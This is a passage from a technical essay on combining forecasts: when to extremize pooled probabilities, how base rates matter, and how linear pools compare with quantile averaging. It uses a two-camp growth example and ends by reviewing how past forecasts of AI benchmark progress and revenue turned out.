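The paper tests a version of this rule on 44 superforecasters' predictions of 123 world events, estimating δ and λ from the forecasts themselves. Averaging the probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.132 (lower is better), averaging the log odds gave 0.128, and the model gave 0.123. This is encouraging, but the test was mild. Only 23 of the events happened, so pushing low probabilities lower improved the score on most questions.

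Extremizing generally works, but elite teams are an exception. According to Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs very little extremizing or none, probably because the members are well informed and share what they know. More expertise should call for more extremizing if the overlap in what forecasters know stays the same, but the people in these tournaments who rated their own expertise highly seemed to need less, perhaps because experts know many of the same things.

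### Away from the base rate, not from one half

The simple formula pushes every forecast away from 0.5, which is wrong when the event is usually rare or usually common. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If a panel's average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, its members have on balance seen signs of rain, so extremizing should raise the figure. A better formula measures distances from b, the log odds of the base rate:

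log odds of the pooled forecast = b + d × (average log odds − b).

If the base rate of rain is 20%, pushing a pooled forecast of 30% away from the base rate with d = 2 raises it to 42%. Pushing it away from 50% instead lowers it to 16%, which wrongly counts evidence for rain as evidence against it.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) center *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* on this definition of extremizing. They point out that every forecast already includes the base rate, so an average gives it too much weight. The average can also give too much weight to shared evidence, which causes the opposite problem.

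A lending example adapted from their paper shows both effects. Two analysts forecast whether a new borrower will default. They have no idea how common defaults are, so the base rate is 1/2. Each has seen two past loans. The right forecast is then (defaults seen + 1) / (loans seen + 2). The first analyst saw two defaults and says 3/4. The second saw one default and one repayment and says 1/2. Their average is 0.625.

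If the analysts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, so the right pooled forecast is 4/6, or 0.67, and the coordinator should extremize. If they had one loan in common, it must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Together they then saw three different loans, two of which defaulted, so the right forecast is 3/5, or 0.60. The coordinator should anti-extremize because the average counted the shared default twice.

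The published version of *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022) applied its method to several public data sets and anti-extremized the average in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. Anti-extremizing was needed more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it. After a boom, panelists who disagree about whether the trend will continue will often make forecasts on both sides of the base rate.

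### Two camps reading the same chart

Suppose the planner asks for the chance that the measure grows by more than 1.5 doublings (a factor of about 2.8) next year. The momentum forecaster expects three doublings and the reversion forecaster expects one, both with a standard deviation of one doubling. Their probabilities are 0.93 and 0.31.

A coordinator who thinks the two rules are equally likely to be right should forecast 0.62, the plain average of the two probabilities. Going higher isn't justified, because both forecasters have seen the whole chart, so pooling their knowledge adds no information and leaves the uncertainty about p unchanged. If the coordinator were instead sure that exactly half of the excess growth would carry over, the answer would be 0.69. The log-odds formula with a d of 2 and a base rate of 0.5 gives 0.86, which neither view of p supports.

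Extremizing can also magnify differences that come only from who happened to be recruited. Suppose 30 people say 0.3 and 10 say 0.8. Averaging their log odds gives 0.43, and extremizing with d = 2 lowers that to 0.36. With 10 people at 0.3 and 30 at 0.8, the figures are 0.70 and 0.84. Without any new evidence, the gap between the two panels grows from 27 percentage points to 48.

A serious objection to the claim that the camps hold the same evidence is that, in the model of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, a forecaster's evidence is whatever she uses, not whatever she has access to. On that definition, a momentum forecaster who looks only at recent growth and a reversion forecaster who looks only at the long-run record hold different evidence. But the model also assumes that forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. If p is 0.3, a momentum forecaster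 isn't calibrated in the corresponding sense for growth rates, because growth averages 1.6 doublings when she predicts three. Correcting her forecast gives 1.6, which already uses both the recent rate and the normal one, so the reversion forecaster has nothing to add. The best pooled forecast is therefore 1.6, which lies between the two original forecasts.

The data in an early version of Lichtendahl and colleagues' paper offer a rough test, because the "forecasters" were three machine-learning algorithms trained on the same records. One dataset covered about a million American home loans and the other about 73,000 used cars. Although the algorithms differed only in their rules, the method extremized their average about 80% of the time on each dataset.

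This is at most a weak counterexample, because the push was small. The weights on the three algorithms add up to 1.06 for the loans and 1.08 for the cars, so a forecast on which all three agreed would move outwards by only 6% to 8% on the method's own scale. Much of the apparent extremizing probably came from giving more weight to the best algorithm, whose forecasts the plain average had diluted. The method's log score, a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, was also only about 1% lower than the plain average's.

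In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues divide forecasting error into bias, noise and missing information, and find that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. They recommend choosing a pooling method that suits the source of the disagreement. Extremizing is a remedy for missing information, but the difference between the camps is closer to bias, since each rule tends to miss in a predictable direction after a boom. The remedy for that is to adjust the weight on each camp.

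Some extremizing can still make sense within a trend panel. If one forecaster knows that a competitor is closing and another knows that the price is about to fall, their combined evidence is stronger than either piece alone. But once the coordinator has circulated both facts and collected new forecasts, those forecasts already reflect them and the case for extremizing disappears. Any panel's forecasts will still contain noise, but averaging log odds or taking the median within each camp deals with most of it.

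#### When the camps disagree about the base rate

Extremizing also needs an agreed base rate, and the camps may not have one. Suppose the measure more than quadrupled in two of the last 20 years, both among the last three. The reversion camp would put the base rate at 10%. The momentum camp, which thinks the service has entered a new era, would put it at two-thirds. If the panel's pooled forecast is 40%, extremizing with a d of 2 moves it to 80% using the reversion camp's base rate and to 18% using the momentum camp's.

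The camps disagree about how to extremize for the same reason they disagreed in the first place, so the formula can't resolve their disagreement. When d is 1, the base rate drops out of the formula and the pooled forecast stays at 40%, which is a practical reason not to extremize the average unless both camps accept the same base rate.

### Forecasts of a quantity

Satopää and Ungar also propose extremizing numerical forecasts, such as growth, by moving the average away from the value one would predict with no specific information. Suppose growth is normally one doubling a year. One forecaster knows that a competitor is closing, which should add half a doubling, and another knows of a price cut that should add the same, so each predicts 1.5 doublings. If the two effects add, the right forecast is 2, which is higher than either prediction. If both had known only about the closure, the right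 forecast would be 1.5.

Satopää proves more generally that if forecasters use their different information accurately, a pooling method that always lands strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts is never fully efficient in practice. He also disputes the common explanation that the average fails because it counts shared information too often. In his analysis, the average represents shared information as well as possible but gives too little weight to what only one person knows. Under both accounts, an average works well when forecasters rely on very similar information.

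A coordinator with a long record can check for excessive caution. Satopää and Ungar show that if the individual forecasters are calibrated, a pooled forecast that uses everyone's evidence should vary from question to question at least as much as the most variable individual's forecasts. An average varies less than that unless it gives all its weight to one forecaster. Plotting past outcomes against past pooled forecasts is a simpler check. A slope above 1 means the panel has been too cautious, and a slope below 1 means it has been too bold.

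With two camps, extremizing the average is equivalent to changing the camps' weights. An equal average of the camps gives a forecast of long-run growth + 0.5G. If the coordinator multiplies its distance from long-run growth by a factor α, the forecast becomes long-run growth + 0.5αG, which matches the expected outcome when α = 2p. In the running example, if p is 0.3, α is 0.6, which anti-extremizes the forecast from 2 doublings to 1.6. If p is 0.7, α is 1.4 and the forecast rises to 2.4. A coordinator who has already set the weight on momentum equal to p shouldn't also extremize, because that would count the same judgement twice.

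#### Why a consensus can underreact when its members overreact

Professional economic forecasts seem at first to support extremizing. In a 2020 study of forecasts of American economic and financial series, Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer tested whether forecasters' revisions predicted their later errors. If someone raises a forecast and the outcome then tends to fall short of it, she has overreacted to the news. For most series, individual forecasters overreacted but the consensus, the average of their forecasts, underreacted.

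The two findings are consistent if forecasters receive different news. In the example of the closure and the price cut, if each forecaster exaggerates the effect of her news by 40%, each predicts 1.7 doublings instead of 1.5. Each has overreacted, because growth after one such piece of news would average 1.5 doublings if other news were as likely to be bad as good. But here both pieces are good, so growth is 2 doublings and the consensus of 1.7 is too low. The right correction is to multiply the consensus's distance from normal growth by 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

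If both forecasters had heard only about the closure, they would still predict 1.7, but the expected outcome would be 1.5. Averaging their forecasts would not reduce the overreaction, so the right factor would be 0.5/0.7, or about 0.7.

A trend panel is closer to this last case, because the latest growth figure is public. Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment is the extreme case, because participants saw only the series. At a true p of 0.2, the slope of their forecasts was 0.62, so to correct the average forecast, a coordinator would have had to multiply its distance from normal by about 0.3. The finding about economists therefore doesn't show that a consensus about a trend underreacts, because that depends on how much of the panel's news is private.

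### Looking for evidence that only some forecasters have

If the right factor depends on overlap, a coordinator could try to measure the overlap with another question. In 2019, Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a method called *pivoting*, in which each forecaster gives an estimate and also predicts the average estimate of the others. In the simplest version, the coordinator subtracts the average prediction from the average estimate and adds the difference to the pooled forecast.

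If the panel averages 2 doublings and its members expect the others to average 1.7, the pivoted forecast is 2.3. People have to guess others' forecasts from what they think everyone knows, so their guesses lean towards the shared evidence. The gap between the two averages therefore shows which way the private evidence points.

Pivoting can mislead in a panel with two camps. Suppose the momentum forecaster says 3 and expects everyone else to say the same. The reversion forecaster says 1 but expects the others to average 2.6, because she knows that most people follow trends. Their predictions of others' forecasts average 2.8, so pivoting moves the pooled forecast from 2 down to 1.2. That would be a good move if the reversion forecaster knew something about the service, but she has shown only that she knows something about other forecasters. If both camps know about the split and predict an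 average of 2, pivoting changes nothing.

Drazen Prelec and colleagues (2017) used a similar question to identify minorities who are right. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also tend to know that most others will get it wrong, whereas people who answer Philadelphia expect others to agree. Harrisburg is therefore more popular than the group predicted, which suggests that the minority knows something the majority doesn't.

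Powell, Satopää and colleagues, in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, look for such minorities without asking an extra question. A small group far from the majority stretches one side of the distribution of forecasts, so the distribution's skewness shows which side the minority is on. Their formula is

log odds of the pooled forecast = a + b × (log odds of the average) + c × ∛(excess skewness).

Here b controls the extremizing, and a allows for a base rate other than 0.5. Excess skewness is the skewness beyond that of a beta distribution (a standard distribution on the 0-to-1 scale) with the same average and spread. A positive c moves the forecast towards the minority, and a negative c away from it. The coordinator estimates a, b and c from past questions.

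If 30 forecasts are 0.3 and 10 are 0.8, they average 0.43 and have an excess skewness of 0.93. With illustrative values of 0 for a, 1 for b and 0.5 for c, the pooled forecast rises to 0.55 because the minority's forecasts are higher than the rest.

Powell and colleagues report better accuracy than competing methods on a large collection of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions. On such questions, the minority may often know a fact that others don't. In a trend panel, the momentum camp can be a minority one year and a majority the next, and a c learned when the minority followed reversion gives the coordinator no information about a minority that follows momentum. Weighting each camp separately avoids this problem.

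### Choosing the factor

Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from studies that chose the extremizing factor d to fit known outcomes. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), using forecasts from more than 1,300 experts, argue in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* that a method with a single parameter is robust to overfitting (tuning a method to the quirks of past data). Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, was less comfortable with choosing the factor in hindsight and looked for one derived from theory.

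In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden model a coordinator who picks a pooling method and an adversary who then picks the arrangement of evidence that makes it perform worst. If the adversary has complete freedom, the coordinator can do little, so Neyman and Roughgarden assume, roughly, that each new forecaster adds less to a large group than to a small one. Under that condition, the best fixed factor for pushing the pooled forecast toward the extremes depends only on the number of forecasters and approaches 1.73 as that number grows.

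Sevilla tested the factor on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. All the methods below gave recent forecasts more weight.

| Pooling method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Average log odds | 0.116 |
| Average log odds with d = 1.55, the best value in hindsight | 0.111 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, base rate 0.5 | 0.111 |
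| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, base rate 0.36 | 0.106 |

The theoretical factor did as well as the one fitted in hindsight, so overfitting can't explain the gain on these questions. Moving the base rate from 0.5 to 0.36 helped as much as extremizing had. But 0.36 was the share of these same questions that resolved yes, so that part of the gain depended on hindsight, as Sevilla acknowledges.

The theory also fits the practice only loosely, because Neyman and Roughgarden's result concerns estimates of a quantity, and it was Sevilla who applied it to log odds. In comments on the work, Neyman said that the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspected that a coordinator should extremize less when forecasts are close together, since close forecasts suggest shared evidence. With two camps, that advice could lead the coordinator to extremize too much, because their forecasts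 are far apart even though their evidence is the same.

When many questions have been scored, the coordinator can use them to estimate how much to extremize, if at all. The log-odds rule that Peng and colleagues used for language models does this by learning its coefficients from past forecasts.

Choosing the factor in hindsight is a much bigger problem with a few years of growth data than it was on Metaculus. In the earlier example of three boom years, growth was 2.8 doublings and the equal average of the camps was 2 each time, so a factor of 1.8 fits the record perfectly. In a later boom with a p of 0.3, the extremized forecast misses the expected outcome by 1.2 doublings, three times as much as the plain average does. Fitting even a single parameter can cause this error, because the factor reflects the persistence of one boom. With such a short record, the coordinator should keep the factor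 at 1 and put any view about persistence into the weights, where the panel can see it and argue about it.

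## Combining ranges when forecasters fall into two camps

Suppose the planner runs the service's servers, which can handle a measure of 566, or 2.5 doublings from today's 100. The momentum camp forecasts three doublings and the reversion camp one, and each camp's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Weighting the camps equally gives a pooled forecast of two doublings, or 400. The momentum camp sees a 2% chance of growth that low, and the reversion camp a 2% chance of growth that high.

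TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *3.6.3 More on averaging quantiles* has a starker example, also invented, in which two experts estimate the probability that a dike will fail in severe conditions. One says 5%, with a 90% range (from the 5th to the 95th percentile) of 2% to 10%. The other says 85%, with a range of 75% to 90%. Either expert alone would give the dike's owner clear advice, but averaging their distributions gives a best estimate of 46%, and the course raises the question of what a decision maker could do with it.

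### Averaging probabilities or averaging percentiles

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities forecasters give each outcome. The momentum camp puts the chance of more than 2.5 doublings at 84% and the reversion camp puts it at 0.1%, so a linear pool with equal weights gives 42%.

*Quantile averaging* means averaging the forecasts at each percentile. The camps' medians are 3 and 1 doublings, which average 2. Their 95th percentiles are 3.82 and 1.82, which average 2.82. Doing this for every percentile produces a bell curve centred on 2 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a 16% chance of more than 2.5 doublings.

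| Growth of more than | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 75% | 98% |
| 1.5 doublings | 58% | 84% |
| 2 doublings | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 doublings | 42% | 16% |
| 3 doublings | 25% | 2% |

Both methods always give the same mean, here two doublings, but the spreads differ. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their central forecasts. For two camps with the same standard deviation σ and a weight of w on momentum, that is

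variance of the linear pool = σ² + w(1 − w)G².

In the example this comes to a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, or a standard deviation of 1.12. When the forecasts are bell curves, quantile averaging gives a standard deviation equal to the average of the forecasters' own, 0.5 here, regardless of G. Cooke (2022) shows in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the width of a quantile average never depends on how far apart the experts are. If the camps forecast seven doublings and minus three, the pooled range would be exactly as narrow as before. In the dike example, quantile averaging gives a 90% range of 38.5% to 50%, though one expert thinks anything above 10% is unlikely and the other thinks anything below 75% is unlikely.

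The linear pool also differs in shape from the quantile average, with peaks near one and three doublings and a dip at two, where outcomes are about a quarter as likely as at the peaks. A quantile average of bell curves always has one peak, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes. The linear pool gives a 6% chance that growth falls between 1.75 and 2.25 doublings, against 38% under quantile averaging. With equal weights and equal standard deviations, the linear pool has two peaks only if the camps' central forecasts are more than two standard deviations apart. At a standard deviation of one doubling, the peaks would merge into a single broad one.

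Quantile averaging, like averaging central forecasts, gives different answers depending on whether the forecasts are in doublings or raw numbers. The linear pool gives the same probabilities in either unit, because "more than 2.5 doublings" and "more than 566" are the same event.

### Evidence from other panels

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, compared the two methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better when the linear pool, which averages probabilities, was underconfident and gave ranges that were too wide. Surprisingly, it also did better when the linear pool was overconfident, even though quantile averaging makes the ranges narrower still. Lichtendahl and colleagues suggest that the shape of the quantile average can make up for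 the narrower ranges.

Theory also favours quantile averaging when each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that her 90% ranges contain the outcome 90% of the time. Stephen Hora showed in 2004 that a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) showed that linear pooling tends to increase the spread. A calibrated forecaster's range already allows for everything she doesn't know, including whatever makes other people disagree with her, so adding the disagreement on top counts some of that uncertainty twice. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* uses quantile averaging for this reason, because its weather models were already calibrated and mixing them gave too wide a range.

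Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, keep the pool and correct it afterwards. They record the percentile of the pooled forecast at which each past outcome fell. If the pool is too wide, outcomes bunch around the middle percentiles, and the method reshapes the next forecast to compensate. On nine exchange rates and US inflation, this generally made the probabilities more reliable, and accuracy improved most where the original pool was badly calibrated. A trend panel with ten annual outcomes gives too few percentiles to estimate this correction.

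Cooke's evidence, by contrast, supports the linear pool over quantile averaging. He used 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for 580 quantities with known true values, and tested whether the true values fell in each part of the pooled ranges as often as they should. The test rejected quantile averaging at the 5% level in 28 studies and the equal-weight linear pool in only two. The cause was probably the experts' own overconfidence, because only 26% of them passed the same test individually. A quantile average is about as wide as the average expert's range, so it is overconfident too, while the linear pool's extra spread offsets the experts' overconfidence.

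Results elsewhere are mixed. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) cites two studies of electricity prices that favoured the linear pool, one that favoured quantile averaging, and a study of wave heights that found little difference. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* (Yu, Taylor and Meng) compares the two methods on weekly Covid deaths in the United States. Quantile averaging was about 12% more accurate than the linear pool for the country as a whole but 4.5% less accurate across all 52 series, most of them for single states.

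Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between the linear pool and quantile averaging. On a chart of cumulative probability, the linear pool averages the forecasters' curves vertically, quantile averaging averages them horizontally, and the compromise averages them along a slanted line. They suggest choosing among the three using past data. If the linear pool and quantile averaging have both given ranges that were too wide, they suggest quantile averaging, and if both were too narrow, the linear pool. The slanted line suits cases where the linear pool was too wide and quantile averaging too narrow.

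The result that favours quantile averaging assumes calibrated forecasters, and these two camps can't both be calibrated. Their 90% ranges, 2.18 to 3.82 doublings and 0.18 to 1.82, don't overlap, so no outcome can fall inside both. Over many such booms, the shares of outcomes inside the two ranges can add up to at most 100%. If both camps were calibrated, the shares would add up to 180%. At least one camp is badly overconfident, and the coordinator doesn't know which.

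### Whether the trend holds, breaks or fades

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that when nobody can check past performance, the choice between the linear pool and quantile averaging should depend on why the forecasts differ. The linear pool suits forecasts that describe alternative futures, and quantile averaging suits forecasts that are noisy versions of the same one.

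They tested this on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Two of their models assumed that immunity wears off and two assumed that it lasts. The linear pool's forecast of total cases had one peak between 500 and 1,000, for an outbreak that dies out, and another between 1,500 and 2,000, for a disease that keeps circulating. Quantile averaging moved the upper peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, between the two results the models predicted. When the researchers generated outcomes under a range of assumptions, the linear pool scored better on 84% of the outcomes.

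They also forecast the peak number of weekly cases, which hardly depends on whether immunity lasts. For this forecast, the models differed mainly in their assumptions about how fast the disease spreads. When the true speed was the average of those assumptions, quantile averaging scored better on 71% of outcomes. Real epidemics would be messier, since these outcomes came from the same kind of model as the forecasts. But the simulation isolates the reason for the disagreement, which real data rarely allow.

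For two camps, the reason is persistence. Growth next year is long-run growth + pG + e, where e is the common shock. If p and the shock are unrelated,

variance of growth = G² × variance of p + variance of the shock.

The linear pool is exactly right if p is either 0 or 1, and quantile averaging is exactly right if p is certain to equal the weight on momentum. The four views below all have an average p of 0.5, with a G of 2 and a shock of 0.5 doublings.

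| View of persistence | Standard deviation of growth | Chance of more than 2.5 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| p is exactly 0.5 (quantile averaging) | 0.50 | 16% |
| p is near 0.5, give or take 0.2 (a bell curve) | 0.64 | 22% |
| p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 27% |
| p is 0 or 1, equally likely (linear pool) | 1.12 | 42% |

If the excess growth has one cause that will either continue or stop, such as an exclusive contract up for renewal, the coordinator should use the linear pool and keep both peaks. If the growth has several causes that will fade at different speeds, p probably lies somewhere in between. Quantile averaging is then a reasonable shortcut. *Forecast combinations* cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which it did better than the linear pool when individual forecasts had large biases, and the two camps' biases cancel if p is near 0.5. But quantile averaging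 leaves out doubt about p, so it is better to choose an average and a spread for p directly, as in the middle rows of the table.

Past booms in similar measures can help settle which view is right. For each boom, the coordinator divides the following year's growth above normal by G. If the results cluster near 0 and 1, these trends tend to either stop or continue, and if they cluster around 0.4, the trends tend to fade. The estimates are noisy, since a shock of half a doubling moves each one by 0.25 when G is 2.

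If p is 0 or 1, the 90% range from quantile averaging, 1.18 to 2.82 doublings, will contain the outcome only 36% of the time. If p is 0.5, the linear pool's 90% range, 0.36 to 3.64 doublings, will contain it 99.9% of the time. A planner whose range is too narrow may run out of servers, while one whose range is too wide may pay for servers she doesn't need. Running out is probably worse for most planners, which favours the linear pool when the evidence is unclear, but a planner with a tight budget could reasonably disagree.

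Both pools use the camps' estimate of half a doubling for the typical common shock, but Cooke's experts suggest that such estimates are often too small. The coordinator should instead measure the typical shock from the panel's past errors. If it is 0.8 doublings, the standard deviation in the second row rises from 0.64 to 0.89 and the chance of exceeding capacity rises from 22% to 29%.

### Panels with many members

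Forecasters in the same camp usually differ for small reasons, such as slightly different estimates of recent growth. Three momentum forecasters who predict 2.7, 3 and 3.3 doublings are probably giving noisy versions of the same forecast. So the coordinator can average quantiles within each camp, then combine the camps with the linear pool if the trend will either hold or break. Howerton and colleagues note that when forecasts fall into groups with shared assumptions, they may need one method within groups and another across them.

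A median across the whole panel is riskier. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the forecasters' probabilities at each outcome, and shows that this is better calibrated than averaging them when the forecasters are independent and calibrated. Forecasters in a split panel are neither independent nor calibrated, and their median follows the larger camp, so the estimated chance of exceeding the servers' capacity would be either 0.1% or 84%, depending on which camp is larger.

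### What to tell the planner

A planner needs the pooled result and enough detail to see where it came from. For the running example, if the trend will either hold or break, the coordinator could report this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Momentum camp | 800, with a 90% range of 452 to 1,415 |
| Reversion camp | 200, with a 90% range of 113 to 354 |
| Weight on momentum | 0.5, with the reason for choosing it |
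| Pooled 90% range | 128 to 1,247, with peaks near 200 and 800 |
| Chance of exceeding 566 | 42% |
| The same chance if the weight were 0.3 or 0.7 | 25% or 59% |

The pooled range isn't enough by itself, because it doesn't show the gap between the camps. There is only a 4% chance that the value falls between 354 and 452, which includes the pooled forecast of 400.

The weight comes from the coordinator's estimate of persistence. A planner who disagrees with it can easily substitute another in the linear pool. The chance of exceeding capacity is w × 84% + (1 − w) × 0.1%, where w is the weight on momentum, so each extra tenth of weight adds about 8 percentage points. The 42% needs no extremizing, since both camps read the same chart.

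Giving the smaller camp a low weight doesn't remove it from the range. In the dike example, if the expert who expects failure gets a weight of 0.1, the pooled best estimate falls to 6%, but the 90% range still runs from 2% to 86%. Cooke mentions that some researchers, including M. G. Morgan, advise against combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. Reporting each camp separately also serves readers who agree with that advice.

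Seeing both peaks can change a planner's decision. If she sees only the central forecast of 400, she would conclude that her servers are sufficient. The two peaks show that she has more than enough servers if growth returns to normal and far too few if the boom continues. She could negotiate an option to add servers and decide in six months. By then the measure should be near 283 if it is still doubling three times a year, and near 141 if it has slowed to one doubling a year. At the faster pace, she would then have about four months before it reached 566.

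## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters of AI progress have faced the problem in the running example since about 2024, when progress sped up and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies. The panels' own records broadly support his conclusions, though forecasters also expected too much in several cases.

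A panel's median shows how accurate the panel was as a whole. The range of its forecasts shows whether the coordinator could have done better by changing the weights, because a weighted average can't match an outcome outside that range.

### Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

Between 2021 and 2023 Jacob Steinhardt ran some early scored contests in which people forecast how well AI systems would do on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including MATH, a set of competition math problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both forecast too low, and the results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while forecasts from superforecasters at the company Hypermind were the furthest below the results. By the second year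 machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over about five months, they made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of the outcomes were about AI progress, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

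| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes were within the range these groups thought possible, but near its fast end. A coordinator who gave the experts more weight would have come closer to all four outcomes but still forecast too low.

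The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that the same people overestimated progress in green technology after underestimating it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both cases, the outcome fell outside the range between the two medians, so no weighted average of them would have matched it. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Giving experts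 more weight because of their AI forecasts would have made the combined hydrogen forecast worse.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one forecasting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or measures that moved slowly. The result favours neither camp, because when a measure moves slowly and steadily, G is close to zero and both rules give almost the same forecast.

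Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. Individual mistakes cancelled out across the tournament's 38 questions taken together, but this doesn't show that they did so on the AI questions, where both groups leaned the same way.

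### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The next panel expected fast progress from the start. The AI Digest, a website about AI, invited its newsletter readers and X followers to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

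Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Many respondents also gave an 80% range for each answer.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
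| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The median was moderately too low for OSWorld, 20 points too low for Cybench and seven points too high for SWE-Bench Verified. On every benchmark, at least 70% of the respondents' ranges contained the outcome, so their uncertainty was about right. The OSWorld share probably refers to an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later revised.

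The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The combined median came within a point. The two groups fell on either side of the score because they answered at different times, so the result is little evidence for combining forecasters who disagree about whether trends continue. Most coordinators would have discarded the older forecasts as out of date and got a less accurate median.

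Other errors came from assumptions that had little to do with trends. Many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores, which might suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. Some expected the SWE-Bench Verified score to climb quickly to its ceiling of around 90%, as scores on other benchmarks had. A coordinator who saw only the numerical forecasts might have put the first group in the reversion camp and the second in the momentum camp.

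The respondents also fell roughly into two camps. People who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later. The first group's average accuracy score was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. This small difference favours the second group, but one at least as large would appear by chance about 39% of the time. Weighting people by their general optimism about AI would not have helped the coordinator here.

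The revenue forecasts missed by much more. The organisers gave respondents an outdated starting figure that used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, but this explains only part of the error. Epoch AI put the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their answers assumed revenue would grow by a factor of two to three a year, and even tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times. Averaging forecasts within the assumed range could not help, because both ends were too low.

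The same respondents overestimated how quickly the public would start to worry. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

#### A scenario that was faster than the panels

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI might advance to superhuman ability. 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, but their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

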